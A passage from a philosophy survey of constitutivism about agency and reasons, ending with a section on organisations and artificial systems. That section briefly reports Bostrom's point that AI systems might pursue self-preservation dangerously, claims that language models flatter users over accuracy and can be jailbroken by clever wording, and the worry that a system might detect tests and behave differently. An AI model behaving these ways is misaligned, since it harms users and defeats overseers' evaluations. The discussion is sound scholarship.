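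They disagree in the same way about the shmagent that understands why the child is crying. For a realist, the child's hunger can be a reason for the shmagent to leave the food, even if the shmagent lacks the aim of self-understanding or any commitment to universal law. A constitutivist who thinks agency requires that aim or that commitment has to deny this.

Realists may disagree about whether a fox has a reason to leave the hens alone. Some might say it doesn't, because a being has a reason only if it can recognise and respond to it. On this view, the shmagent would still have a reason to leave the bread. But Silverstein notes that Enoch sometimes seems to allow reasons for behaviour that a being could not reach by reasoning. If so, even the fox might have a reason to leave the hens alone, though nobody could expect it to recognise that reason.

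A realist could also agree with a constitutivist about which beings are agents and which of them have reasons for action. Paakkunainen describes "tracking" views, such as Joseph Raz's, on which agents by nature respond to reasons that exist independently of them. A realist with such a view might disagree with a constitutivist only about whether agency explains the reasons or the reasons help to explain agency. A shmagent therefore divides realists from constitutivists only if it can respond to reasons but lacks the feature from which constitutivists derive them.

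### Blame, criticism and restraint

If the shmagent in the kitchen has no reason to leave the food alone, it does not make sense to blame it, because blaming someone implies that she had a reason to act differently and is answerable for ignoring it. Punishing the shmagent on the grounds that it deserves to suffer would be a mistake for the same reason. The parents might still shout at it to drive it away, but they could not truthfully tell it that it ought to have left the bread alone.

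Being exempt is different from having an excuse. A man who steals because someone has threatened his family has an excuse, but he still had a reason not to steal, and he may owe the owner an apology or repayment. An exempt being does not need an excuse, because it has not broken any norm that applies to it.

We can still say that the thefts are bad for the children, and if the norms of belief bind the shmagent, we can also criticise its beliefs. Suppose it looks at one bare shelf and concludes that there is no food left in the house. It would then be at fault for that conclusion, but not for letting the children go hungry.

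The parents may still restrain the shmagent, but the norms of action bind them when they do. If the shmagent can suffer, Korsgaard's argument about animals suggests that the parents should not treat it however they like, so they might have obligations to it even though it has none to them.

People cannot use this exemption as a loophole. Suppose a man plans to rob a neighbour and takes a drug that will suspend his agency while his body carries out the plan. He is still an agent when he decides to take the drug, so on Silverstein's account the norm of action governs that decision, and he can be at fault for it because he knew it would lead to the robbery. The norm applies to him again when the drug wears off, and it may require him to return what he took.

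The exemption would be much harder to accept if it covered ordinary burglars. We blame burglars without checking whether they are committed to universal law. If moral norms come only from thick agency, and a burglar lacks it, a constitutivist has to stop blaming him or base the blame on something else. She could count him as an agent because he acts for reasons, but she would then have to derive a norm against burglary from the agency he has. A realist can blame him without settling what agency is, provided the burglar could recognise the harm to the owners as a reason against the burglary and respond to it.

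## 2012 to 2026: reasoners outside agency that still have reasons, and agency as a social standing

A shmagent is awkward for constitutivists if it is capable enough to understand why a hungry child is crying. Leffler bases a new version of the shmagency objection on such beings. He accepts Ferrero's point that no agent can ask from outside agency whether to be an agent. But he thinks some beings could ask this without ever having been agents, and that they would still have reasons for action.

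Leffler introduces these beings to support the second of his two premises. The first is that if constitutivism is true, we cannot escape the conditions of agency that explain our practical reasons, and the second is that we can. To escape a condition is to lack it, whether or not one ought to have it. The argument concerns reasons that are "normatively forceful", meaning that a person cannot legitimately ignore them just because she wants something else. Leffler leaves constitutivism about belief aside, since it isn't obviously implausible that only a being with beliefs has reasons for belief.

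### Martians that weigh reasons

Leffler's "sophisticated shmagent" is intelligent and knowledgeable. It seems to deliberate, reflect on what it does and prefer some courses of action to others by different degrees, and it seems able to say why it did something if asked. Leffler says only that it seems to do these things because, on the theories he is criticising, only agents act. The shmagent lacks at least one of the features that constitutivists use to explain reasons, and it may lack all of them.

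He aims his two examples at Korsgaard. His Martians' behaviour comes from pairs of beliefs and desires, as Hume's followers think ours does. His Saturnians have "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate behaviour. Maxims and universal laws play no part in either psychology, so if Korsgaard is right about agency, neither kind of being is an agent.

To show that Martians have reasons, Leffler lists the features people usually attribute to reasons. Reasons are facts that count in favour of something for someone, and they have force for whoever has them. They depend on natural facts, differ in weight, combine into an overall verdict and affect deliberation. Suppose a Martian has to cross a hot plain to reach water. It counts the painful heat against going and its thirst in favour, gives the thirst more weight, and goes. This case seems to have every feature on the list.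 Leffler thinks these considerations have the same role for the Martian that reasons have for us, even if we call them "shmeasons".

Leffler's case is least secure on the force of the Martian's reasons. He grants that he has given them only a weak kind of force, in that certain facts seem to the Martian relevant to what it should do. This is less than his own definition requires. Nothing in his description implies that the Martian would be wrong to ignore its thirst if it stopped caring about it. He invites readers to add whatever theory of force they prefer, but a constitutivist will object that this leaves out the hard part, which is explaining force.

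If Martians have reasons, they can ask whether to become agents. Leffler says the answer would matter to them because as agents they would be subject to different norms. Silverstein had argued that a shmagent cannot be asking for a reason for action, because only agents can have one. Leffler thinks the Martians show that this is false.

Even so, the Martians do not show that *we* can escape the conditions of agency, and Leffler concedes that we might be unable to become like them. He answers that similar reasons call for a similar explanation. If a Martian has a reason to drink without any commitment to universal law, then such a commitment probably does not explain Anna's reason to drink either. This argument is better than the one with two premises because it does not require anyone to escape the conditions of agency. It is not conclusive, because similar things can have different sources.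 Two people may owe the same sum, one because she borrowed it and the other because she lost a bet. Leffler has to show that reasons are not like debts in this respect.

### Is a Martian an agent under another name?

The best constitutivist reply is the one Ferrero gave about Enoch's shmagent. A Martian weighs facts and acts on its conclusion, so it is an agent under the concept everyone shares. The example therefore shows at most that Korsgaard's conception of agency is wrong.

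Leffler tries to prevent this reply by granting, for the sake of argument, that Korsgaard is right about agency. But this concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his description. If Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing is sound, a Martian that weighs heat against thirst has a general principle of choice, even if it has never thought about maxims. If it has no principle, its strongest desire moves it, and it isn't weighing anything. Leffler says in a note that it would take a lot of argument to show that beliefs and desires require the categorical imperative. He is right, but Korsgaard offers such an argument, and he cannot easily grant her account of agency while assuming that her argument for it fails.

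One problem with the reply is that a Martian that robs its neighbours can, like the burglar, have the sort of general principle that Korsgaard's argument requires. The reply also helps Velleman less, because weighing heat against thirst does not obviously involve aiming to understand oneself. If the Martian is an agent, it therefore looks like a counterexample to his theory.

A constitutivist could instead say that Martians are a different kind of agent, with a different kind of reasons. Douglas Lavin has defended the idea of several forms of rational agency, and Korsgaard treats animals in a similar way. Leffler finds this reply disingenuous for Martians, because he can give them any capacities a being needs to have reasons in the ordinary sense. But each capacity he adds makes it harder to deny that Martians are agents like us.

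### Partial constitutivism

Some philosophers reject Leffler's first premise. They explain our reasons by features of agency that we ought to have, or are justified in having, whether or not we have them. Leffler calls this view partial constitutivism, because their explanation starts with at least one norm. Michael Bratman, for example, defends the norms of planning by appealing to the value of governing ourselves.

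Leffler's main example is Smith, who explains a person's reasons by what that person's ideal counterpart would want. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be ideal, so it might even cover Martians.

Leffler objects that the value of ideal agency does not settle how we should respond to it. Perhaps we should get as close to the ideal as possible, or perhaps getting fairly close is enough, and these answers may support different reasons. For example, the ideal knife is perfectly sharp, but someone who wants a slice of bread only needs one that will cut it. So one can ask why anyone should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one who is slightly less perfect.

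Leffler also describes an adviser who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are circular, so she is not fully coherent. But she likes spaghetti Bolognese better than any of these dishes, so the circle never affects what she recommends. Leffler does not see why your reasons should depend on a fully coherent adviser's desires rather than hers.

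These examples are not equally convincing. The circle in her preferences would matter as soon as the shop ran out of mince, because for every remaining dish there would be another that she preferred. And someone can be content with rough advice without thinking that it settles what is true, just as a walker may be happy with a cheap map even if it shows a bridge that doesn't exist.

The objection is more serious for Smith's claim that a maximally coherent agent would want to help other people. A slightly less coherent adviser might know the world well, be good at getting what she wants, and care nothing for strangers. So Smith's torturer has a reason to stop if his reasons depend on the maximally coherent adviser, but perhaps not if they depend on the less coherent one. Smith gives the ideal adviser authority because we find out what we have reason to do by deliberating well, and Leffler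 replies that deliberating well enough might be sufficient. He allows that constitutivists could first work out how we should treat the value of agency, but they would then be answering a hard normative question before they could use agency to explain our reasons.

### Walden's criticism of Korsgaard

Social constitutivists, unlike the philosophers discussed so far, think that whether a being is an agent depends on other people as well as on its own psychology. Walden's chapter *Laws of nature, laws of freedom, and the social construction of normativity* (2012) argues that agency is an emergent property, like those that biology and economics study, and that agents construct it by interacting with one another. It also argues that following Kant's principle of the realm of ends is a condition of agency. Walden's *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018) connects these claims by arguing that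 being an agent commits someone to negotiating with other agents about what agency is, and that this negotiation is the same thing as making common laws for a realm of ends.

The later paper also criticises Korsgaard. Her ideal agent is efficacious and autonomous, and Walden points out that somebody could apparently be both while living alone. He examines the argument by which she tries to bring in other people in *Self-Constitution*, and reconstructs it in four steps:

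1. To interact with someone, in the sense of deliberating and acting together, I must respect her humanity.
2. I must interact with myself, because my present and future selves have to act together.
3. I cannot restrict this interaction to myself or to any other chosen group, because selves are formed by acting and so are not fixed in advance.
4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

Walden rejects the third step. He imagines homesteaders on a prairie with no property lines. A neighbour suggests to one who has just begun to build that they help each other or even put up a double house. The builder can sensibly say that she would rather work on just her own house, although she hasn't decided exactly where it will end. In the same way, I can refuse to join my life to somebody else's before I have finished making myself who I am.

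Walden adds that the conclusion would not follow even if every exact boundary were arbitrary. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but someone with a quarter of a million hairs is still not bald. Similarly, the group of people I must interact with may have no exact limit, but some people are clearly outside it. These objections are convincing, and they explain why Walden wants other people to be part of agency from the beginning.

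### Agency and interpretation

Walden's own argument starts from what makes it possible for others to understand us:

1. An agent must have attitudes that are about things in the world, such as beliefs and intentions.
2. A being has such an attitude only if a fully informed interpreter could see that it has it.
3. A reflective agent, who examines her grounds for acting, must be sensitive to the conditions that make her actions possible. These include being interpretable.
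4. Interpretation is a shared practice, in which interpreters have authority rather as an umpire does in baseball.
5. So a reflective agent must recognise other people's authority to tell her that what she thinks or does makes no sense.
6. People interpret one another by using their general capacity to reason. So she must respect them as reasoners, and not only as interpreters.

Walden illustrates the second step with Nigel, who wants to blow up Windsor Castle. Nigel's guidebook confuses the castle with Buckingham Palace, so all his plans concern the palace. Walden thinks Nigel has failed to form an intention about the castle, even though he believes he has one. An intention of his would be about the castle only if something in his relation to the castle made it so, and other people could in principle observe this connection.

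The same step causes a problem for the Weather Watchers. An interpreter could see that a storm was approaching a Watcher, but nothing the Watcher did would show whether it hoped for the storm or dreaded it. If Walden is right, it may do neither. He allows for private sensations that no interpreter could detect, but dreading a storm is an attitude about the storm, not just a sensation. Strawson could reply that the Watcher plainly could dread the storm, so having an attitude does not require being interpretable.

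The fourth step depends on a distinction between brute and institutional conditions. It is a brute fact that a man's gut is too small for him to eat his own weight in hot dogs, but an institutional fact that he cannot strike out a batter unless he is the pitcher. Walden thinks being interpretable is more like the institutional kind. He compares it to a game of make-believe, in which the players collectively determine what counts as pretending to dig a grave. They may discount the opinion of a player who sees insults everywhere, but there is no further fact beyond what sensible players would say.

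A confidence trickster might treat how others interpret him as a brute fact to predict. Walden would say that he fails to recognise other people's authority as interpreters. But the trickster's victims are badly informed, so their opinions do not affect what he intends, and it is not obvious why he should defer to them. Walden answers that even badly informed interpreters belong to the practice that makes the trickster's intentions possible. This supports a general respect for interpreters but not much deference to any one of them.

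Getting from respect for interpreters to morality is even harder. Walden considers a mugger who makes his intentions clear to his victim, Felix, and so seems to respect him as an interpreter while ignoring Felix's objection to being robbed. Walden replies that Felix's judgments about what makes sense are bound up with his judgments about right and wrong, so nobody can respect only some of them. But a baseball player can accept an umpire's decisions about strikes without accepting his opinions about the player's marriage, although the umpire uses the same mind for both. Walden also leaves open how much weight Felix's objection has, so the argument does not yet show that the mugger must stop.

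### Samuel's Hegelian version

Walden requires only that somebody could interpret an agent, but Samuel (2022) argues in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* that an agent needs actual relations with others. He draws on J. G. Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that people become conscious of themselves by recognising one another.

Samuel objects that Korsgaard seems to turn what we owe to others into something we owe to ourselves. Suppose you promise yourself to smile at strangers, and then walk past one without smiling. You have broken your promise, but you have not wronged the stranger, because you did not owe her the smile. If all your obligations come from your need to constitute yourself, it is unclear how you could wrong anyone else.

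To recognise something, in Samuel's sense, is to treat it as having a certain practical significance. People can recognise a cup as holy by handling it with care, without saying so. Recognising a person involves treating her as someone who can recognise things herself, so if she handles a plain bowl as though it were holy, I have to consider whether I have missed something. For the recognition to be mutual, both of us must also be aware of it. If two friends each see the other reflected in a window, and neither knows that the other has noticed, they recognise each other, but their recognition is not mutual.

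Samuel thinks this relation lets us step back from our desires. When someone whose judgment I recognise disagrees with me, I begin to ask whether my desire is a good reason. This may seem circular, since I must be recognised as an agent to become one. He replies that we already recognise one another by the time we can reflect on the relation, and that nobody builds it piece by piece.

Unlike Korsgaard, Samuel does not try to deduce morality from agency. He compares agency to the capacity for language. Nobody can speak without speaking a particular language, but the capacity doesn't determine whether a child will speak English or Mandarin. Mutual recognition likewise exists only in particular forms of social life, such as families, courts and nations, and these determine what people owe one another. If a man wanders into a trial, reaches the stand and truthfully describes the crime, he has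 not testified, because nobody has recognised him as a witness. Samuel thinks even being a person is a standing of this sort, and that it developed as ideas of religious and civic equality became more general.

Scholars dispute whether Hegel would agree. Stein (2014) argues in *Hegel and Kant on rational willing* that both critics and supporters misrepresent Hegel when they say that, on his view, the will gets its content from history or practices of recognition.

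### An isolated genius and a reasoner in company

A genius who had grown up without ever meeting another mind could still build a shelter, store grain for the spring and work out a good deal of geometry. She would be acting intentionally, so she would be an agent in the standard sense. Walden can agree that she would have intentions, since an interpreter who watched her could see what they were. She would have no interpreters to respect, but she might be ready to respect them if any arrived.

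On Samuel's account, she is not an agent, because she has never stood in a relation of mutual recognition. She may be more like the wren that Peterson and Samuel describe in *The Right and the Wren* (2021). A wren has likes and dislikes but knows little of other minds, so it presumably does not experience its likes and dislikes as belonging only to itself. A hermit is different, because his idea of himself comes from the society he left.

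This verdict on the genius is hard to accept. If she finds a mistake in yesterday's proof, she has treated her own judgment as fallible, and she could do the same with her hunger when she wonders whether to eat the grain. Samuel distinguishes being corrected by another person from noticing that an instrument's reading is false, and he thinks only the first creates the necessary distance from oneself. Humans may learn to reflect this way, but it does not follow that every being must. The verdict also has an odd consequence for the hypothetical imperative. If she intends to plant the grain in spring and eats it all in winter, she seems to be at fault by her own standards, whether or not anyone has ever recognised her.

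Leffler describes his Martians as good candidates for taking part in the practice of giving reasons. If they do take part, and recognise the people they argue with, social constitutivists can count them as agents whatever their psychology is like. To challenge social constitutivists, Leffler would have to imagine Martians that deliberate without recognising anyone, and these would raise the same difficulty as the genius.

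An answering reasoner may also become an agent by interacting with others, but conversation alone is not enough. Anna and the reasoner each reconsider their verdicts when the other objects, and each treats the other's judgment as something that could show their own to be wrong. But Samuel still takes agency to be acting on considerations that one endorses as reasons, and so far the reasoner has not acted on any.

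Its standing could change this. The man who wandered into the courtroom might say exactly what a witness would say, but only recognition as a witness would make his words testimony. Similarly, if Anna and the reasoner come to recognise it as her adviser, its answers count as advice, and she can hold it to what it told her last week. If it then withdraws last week's answer because it accepts that an adviser should not leave a client with a false belief, it is doing something for a reason, so it is an agent in that role and the norms of the role bind it. But if its corrections merely come to it, as its answers do, only Anna treats it as an adviser, so the recognition is not mutual.

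### Who gets to be an agent

If agency depends on recognition, it seems that people could deprive others of it by refusing to recognise them. A court can refuse to hear enslaved people as witnesses, and under its rules their words are then not testimony. It would be much worse if a society could deprive them of agency in the same way. A constitutivist would have to conclude that they had no reasons for action, and perhaps that nobody owed them respect. Samuel admits that his view may seem conservative to people who find their society oppressive. He denies that anyone can criticise a whole society from a standpoint outside history.

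Samuel's view does allow criticism of a society from within. Slaveholders give orders, demand explanations and punish lies, so they treat enslaved people as beings who understand reasons and can answer for what they do. They rely on recognition that they officially deny. Enslaved people also recognise one another, whatever the courts rule. Samuel thinks the general idea of a person developed as people worked through contradictions between the communities they belonged to, and this looks like one such contradiction. But the criticism would not apply to a society that avoided the contradiction by never speaking to the people it excluded.

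Walden can give a stronger reply, because on his account nobody can admit or exclude others at will. Anyone who can reason qualifies as an interpreter, and interpreters may not arbitrarily refuse to make sense of someone. If a bigot hears only noise when an enslaved man speaks, this does not show that the man has no intentions, since a fair and informed listener would understand him. The reply does not protect beings that cannot reason, such as young children and most other animals, though Walden hopes that Kantians can find another way to protect them.

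The reply also makes agency less social than it first appeared. The excluded man is still an agent because his agency depends on what he can do and what others could understand, not on whether any community has accepted him. A constitutivist who relies on this reply must also count the isolated genius as an agent, since the same is true of her. By the same reasoning, Anna cannot make the answering reasoner an agent just by accepting it as her adviser.

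## 2012 to 2026: organisations and artificial systems as test cases

If agency depends on what a being can do rather than on who has accepted it, companies and computer programs might be agents too. Some of them resemble the imaginary beings in the debate about constitutivism, except that people already have to deal with them.

### Superintelligence without full rationality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which includes skill at prediction and planning. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

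The sand-counter is a merely instrumental reasoner, however brilliant it is. It is also close to Kant's calculating being, which added up satisfactions, although the sand-counter need not enjoy anything.

Bostrom says that a system could have perfect instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty "constitutive of rationality proper". Such a system might not act on moral truths even if a fully rational being would recognise and act on them, as he is willing to suppose. He compares it to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning.

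Kantians can accept all of this. If the sand-counter lacks a will in Kant's sense, his arguments do not apply to it, and if it has one, the moral law binds it and it acts badly. We cannot predict its behaviour from either answer, because a being can be bound by a norm and still break it, as the man who poisoned his business partner did. Korsgaard could be right about every rational agent, and it might still be dangerous to get in this machine's way. Bostrom focuses on intelligence for this reason. He warns that we should not let normative questions make us overlook very powerful systems that fail to meet substantial normative criteria.

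The caveat also limits his thesis, since it leaves open whether anything could be both rational in the full sense and indifferent to morality. A constitutivist can still hold that this is impossible.

### Whether intelligence would change a system's goals

In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), John Danaher accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game" with the word "intelligence". He suggests that Parfit's example, if it works, does so because nobody with great skill at prediction and planning could remain indifferent to their own future Tuesdays. In that case, having the instrumental skills would require the richer kind of rationality. Danaher is sympathetic to this idea, having tried to defend the view that moral facts are built from the basic elements of practical rationality.

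However, the man does not obviously plan badly. Suppose that on Sunday he books an agonising dental treatment for Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. He predicts correctly how much it will hurt and finds the cheapest dentist. On Tuesday he will wish he had chosen differently, but this shows that he made a mistake on Sunday only if he should give weight to what he will care about later. Skill at finding means does not seem to require him to do that. Danaher himself says it is difficult to settle in the abstract whether a superintelligent system could have such an attitude.

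Danaher adds that Bostrom's warnings may not depend on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, and that some of these could be dangerous to humans. Danaher thinks this could still be true even if intelligence did constrain final goals. The danger would then depend on whether intelligent systems converged on moral beliefs or on the nihilistic belief that no goal is worth having.

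People who expect a superintelligence to be good often appeal to human examples. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung discusses two such arguments. One is that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence improves moral judgment. The other, from Müller and Cannon, is that humans can reconsider their goals in the light of morality, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung replies that even if a system knows which goals are morally adequate and can adopt them, it will usually have no instrumental reason to. If my only goal is for my football team to win, changing that goal would make a win less likely, because I might join the other side.

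Dung considers only reasons that come from the system's present goal. Kantians believe in other reasons, but his prediction requires only that these do not motivate the system. Korsgaard's argument is also harder to apply to such a system than to an ordinary planner. A person choosing between safety and speed may ask which she has more reason to pursue, but a system with a single final goal never has to choose between final goals.

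A different objection combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it. A superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts and then be motivated to respect them. Dung rejects this objection, and Bostrom's paper contains two ways of resisting it.

A strong enough desire could outweigh the motivation that comes with a moral judgment. Danaher doubts this because he thinks moral beliefs give people decisive reasons and so ought to motivate them strongly. But a reason can be decisive without being a strong motive, as when someone keeps reading a mystery novel even though she has decisive reason to work.

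The other is that a system might be extremely intelligent without forming any motivating beliefs. The answering reasoner seems to be an example, since it can judge that Anna ought to keep a promise without being moved to do anything. An internalist may say that this is not a genuine moral judgment. But then a superintelligence could have the same information about Anna's duties in a form that does not motivate it, and the objection would no longer show that it must behave well.

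### Gewirth's argument applied to machines

András Kornai is more hopeful. In *Bounding the Impact of AGI* (2014), he applies Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with at least the general abilities of humans. For the argument to hold for a machine, the machine must be autonomous, in the sense that it acts voluntarily for purposes, and rational enough to reason about its actions and their consequences. Gewirth's proof must also be valid.

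The sand-counter seems to meet the first two conditions. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have worked on the third by encoding Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Such a check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but not that the premises are true or mean what Gewirth meant. The disputed move from a prudential claim to a moral right has to appear in the formal version, either as a premise or in the rules for words such as "right" and "ought". Korsgaard could therefore accept the formal proof as valid and still reject the premise or rule that allows this move.

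Machines also raise a difficulty for Gewirth's earlier claim that every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. Bostrom points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of a particular copy need not matter as long as something keeps pursuing the same goal. If the sand-counter can leave the job to a copy, it does not have to claim a right to continue existing. It might claim only that nobody should interfere with the counting of sand. This claim rests on the importance of counting sand and not on the machine's agency, so it gives the machine no reason to respect agents who are doing something else.

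Even if every step of Kornai's argument is sound, a machine might be committed to respecting human rights without ever concluding that it is, or might reach that conclusion and not change its behaviour. The argument predicts good behaviour only if the machine also acts on its commitments when they conflict with its goal. Bostrom says an intelligent system might lack this kind of faculty.

### Organisations without consciousness

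Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count organisations as agents in their own right, even though a company has no sensations and feels no remorse. A company can outlive all its members and own property that belongs to none of them, and courts can fine it or break it up. Chai and Railton argue that we can regulate a company without supposing that it has a unified mind or moral emotions. It is enough that it can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and be helped or harmed by what others do.

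This is a reasonable standard for regulation, but it does not show that norms bind a company in the sense that concerns constitutivists. A fine can change what a company does even if the company treats the law only as a cost. A Kantian moral agent must also be able to examine its own principles and act on the result.

An organisation can arguably do this without being conscious. Suppose a building firm has a policy of hiding defects that buyers are unlikely to find. The policy is much like one of Kant's maxims, because it specifies what to do, when to do it and for what purpose. A committee asks whether all builders could follow it, and concludes that buyers would then stop believing builders' assurances, so hiding the defects would no longer work. The firm drops the policy for this reason, and requires its managers to disclose defects even when staying silent would be more profitable. The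 firm has tested a maxim and acted on the result, and none of these steps seems to require it to feel anything. The firm also fits Korsgaard's comparison of a person to a city with a constitution.

The committee members did the reasoning, and the firm depends on people who already understand the test. This is some reason to think the norm binds the members and not the firm. But a firm can owe an apology for something it did before any of its present employees joined. The present employees are not at fault, and the people who were may be dead, so if anything still owes the apology, it is presumably the firm.

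The case covers only organisations that can revise their principles in this way. A firm whose rules allowed it to consider only profit would be a merely instrumental reasoner, and the categorical imperative might not bind it. Its directors would still be bound, because they could ask whether they should be running such a firm.

### Being bound and being built to conform

An engineer might try to apply the building firm's test to an artificial system. Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that designers use the categorical imperative to generate maxims for artificial systems and check whether they could be universal laws. The proposal does not require the systems to be moral agents, and Sanwoolu argues that they are not. A Kantian agent governs itself by a moral law it gives itself, but a program's rules and training data come from outside it, and it cannot choose independently of causes.

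The difference between being bound by a principle and conforming to it is clearest when something goes wrong. Sanwoolu gives the example of banking software that accidentally overpays a customer. The software has failed to meet its specification, but we do not blame it. If a system that checks maxims approves a deceptive advertisement, we can likewise say that it failed its designers' test. The system has not wronged anyone, though its designers may have.

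Sanwoolu relies on Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative, because other formulations refer to humanity as an end or to the autonomy of the will. But the first also mentions the will, since it asks whether you can *will* your maxim as a universal law. A system without a will can only work out whether somebody else could will it. This may be enough for designers who want honest advertisements. The system is then in the same position as an answering reasoner that applies Kant's principle to Anna's conduct.

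The argument that machines lack autonomy because their principles come from outside is less secure. Most people learn from their parents that they should tell the truth, and a Kantian does not conclude that the principle can never become their own. Autonomy depends on whether someone can examine and endorse a principle after acquiring it. Sanwoolu therefore needs to show that artificial systems can't do this, not just that their principles come from outside.

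### Sarma on systems that maximise a score

Sarma (2026) gives a more specific reason for denying that present systems can respond to norms in the preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits*. Sarma's main target is language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of it. Developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

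Sarma argues that norms can govern a system only if it meets two conditions. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no amount of anything else could justify crossing them, which Sarma calls "incommensurability". It must also stop when such a boundary is under threat, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile, which Sarma calls "apophatic responsiveness". Sarma supports the second condition with a regress argument. A system that had to infer that its own reasoning had gone wrong would be relying on the reasoning that was in doubt. A further monitor would need a monitor of its own, and so on. Sarma concludes that whatever makes the system stop must work without inference. Sarma's example is a pilot who sees contradictory instrument readings in a storm and suspends what she is doing because it would be impermissible to continue.

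According to Sarma, a system that maximises a score cannot meet either condition. Suppose accuracy adds 100 to the score and pleasing the user usually adds 10. The system will still sacrifice accuracy as soon as pleasing the user would add 101. It cannot really stop either, because stopping is another option with a score. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument, not a defective agent. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. On Sarma's view, the program did not lie, and the lawyers were mistaken to treat it as something that could give testimony.

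This conclusion depends on the claim that maximising an objective determines everything inside the system. That claim conflates how developers train a model with how the model works afterwards. Training favours models whose answers score well, but a finished language model does not ordinarily calculate the score when it answers a question. Sarma draws a similar distinction for humans. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for their reproductive success, but it produced mechanisms that work by their own logic, so we are not simply maximising reproduction. If natural selection could produce beings that respond to norms, Sarma needs a further argument that selecting models by score could not.

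Sarma also points out that users can get models to break their rules by wording requests cleverly, and concludes that the rules were never real boundaries. This is good evidence that the boundaries are weak, but people can also be talked into lying, and the norm against lying still binds them.

The two conditions are open to dispute. Someone can be subject to the hypothetical imperative without treating anything as absolute, since the imperative always allows her to give up the end. Leffler's Martian, which crosses a hot plain because its thirst outweighs the heat, might be such a being. The two conditions also don't clearly explain what responding to a norm involves. Sarma gives two examples of an alarm that works without inference: a hand pulling away from a hot stove, and a timer that restarts a computer when its software hangs. Neither seems to involve recognising that anything is wrong.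 Sarma says the alarm in a real agent detects a "normative mismatch", but the main thing left to explain is how a system could detect one.

### Commitment without feeling

In *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls treats someone as a person, for political purposes, if she has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which includes the capacity to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of her own good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an artificial system could have both powers without being sentient. They agree with Sarma that present systems fall short, but think developers might be able to deliberately build systems with these powers.

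Acting from a principle is the hardest part to explain without appealing to feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls included it to rule out citizens who obey just laws only while it suits them. They infer that he required a commitment that would survive a change of circumstances, and a system without feelings could have one. Researchers could test for this by placing a system in the majority in some democratic decisions and in the minority in others, to see whether it applies the same principles in both positions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar grant that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently in it. But they cite Kant's remark that we can never be certain of our own motives, and think it unfair to demand more proof from machines than we can give ourselves.

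Reliability is good evidence of commitment, but someone can be reliable without being committed. Suppose a shop's till opens only when the cashier enters the correct change. She always gives customers the right money, but she would do so however much she wanted to cheat, so this does not make her honest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that several mechanisms could serve the function of human motives, including a monitor that intercepts a system's forbidden actions. Sarma regards such filters as management from outside. The cashier's case supports Sarma, at least if the filter works independently of the system's own judgments.

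The objection does not apply to training that changes which considerations a system acts on. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also propose looking inside a model to see whether its representation of a principle causes its choices. This would be a better test than watching its behaviour, because it could distinguish a model that acts on the principle from one whose behaviour merely conforms to it.

Rawls's two powers also suggest a new kind of being, with a sense of justice but no conception of its own good. Unlike the answering reasoner, it would act from its principles as well as understand them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that nobody would need to justify their actions to it, because it would have no ends that others could advance or obstruct. It might still owe justifications to others.

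Whatever powers an artificial system has, it may be unclear what they belong to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think of the moral powers as belonging to someone over a whole life, and doubt that a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could be a person. Chai and Railton point out that a single process may involve several artificial agents, and that developers continually update or replace them. If a developer replaces Anna's adviser overnight, it is hard to say whether the new version is at fault for failing to keep a promise the old version made last week. Organisations have largely solved this problem, because a company's charter and records keep it the same company when its staff change.

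### Why an artificial agent might accept norms

For Sarma, a thing is either an agent or an instrument. Chai and Railton, whose working paper they updated in 2026, instead think that agency comes in many degrees. They list seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, oneself and one's options
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviours
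4. selecting and starting a behaviour
5. planning over time and monitoring oneself
6. learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
7. doing all this more or less independently.

A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has some of these capacities to a low degree, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents. Only more sophisticated agents can also regulate themselves by norms. On this view, we could decide that the vacuum cleaner is an agent without settling whether any norm binds it. Leading language models now also carry out long tasks with tools, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report, so they have several of these capacities to a much higher degree.

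Chai and Railton then argue that artificial agents have reason to care about norms. Like humans, these agents need freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals, so they would benefit from living under rules against coercion and deception. A machine powerful enough to dominate everyone would threaten other machines as well as people, so both would have an interest in preventing such domination. Unlike Gewirth, who starts from similar needs, Chai and Railton claim only that general restraint benefits nearly everyone.

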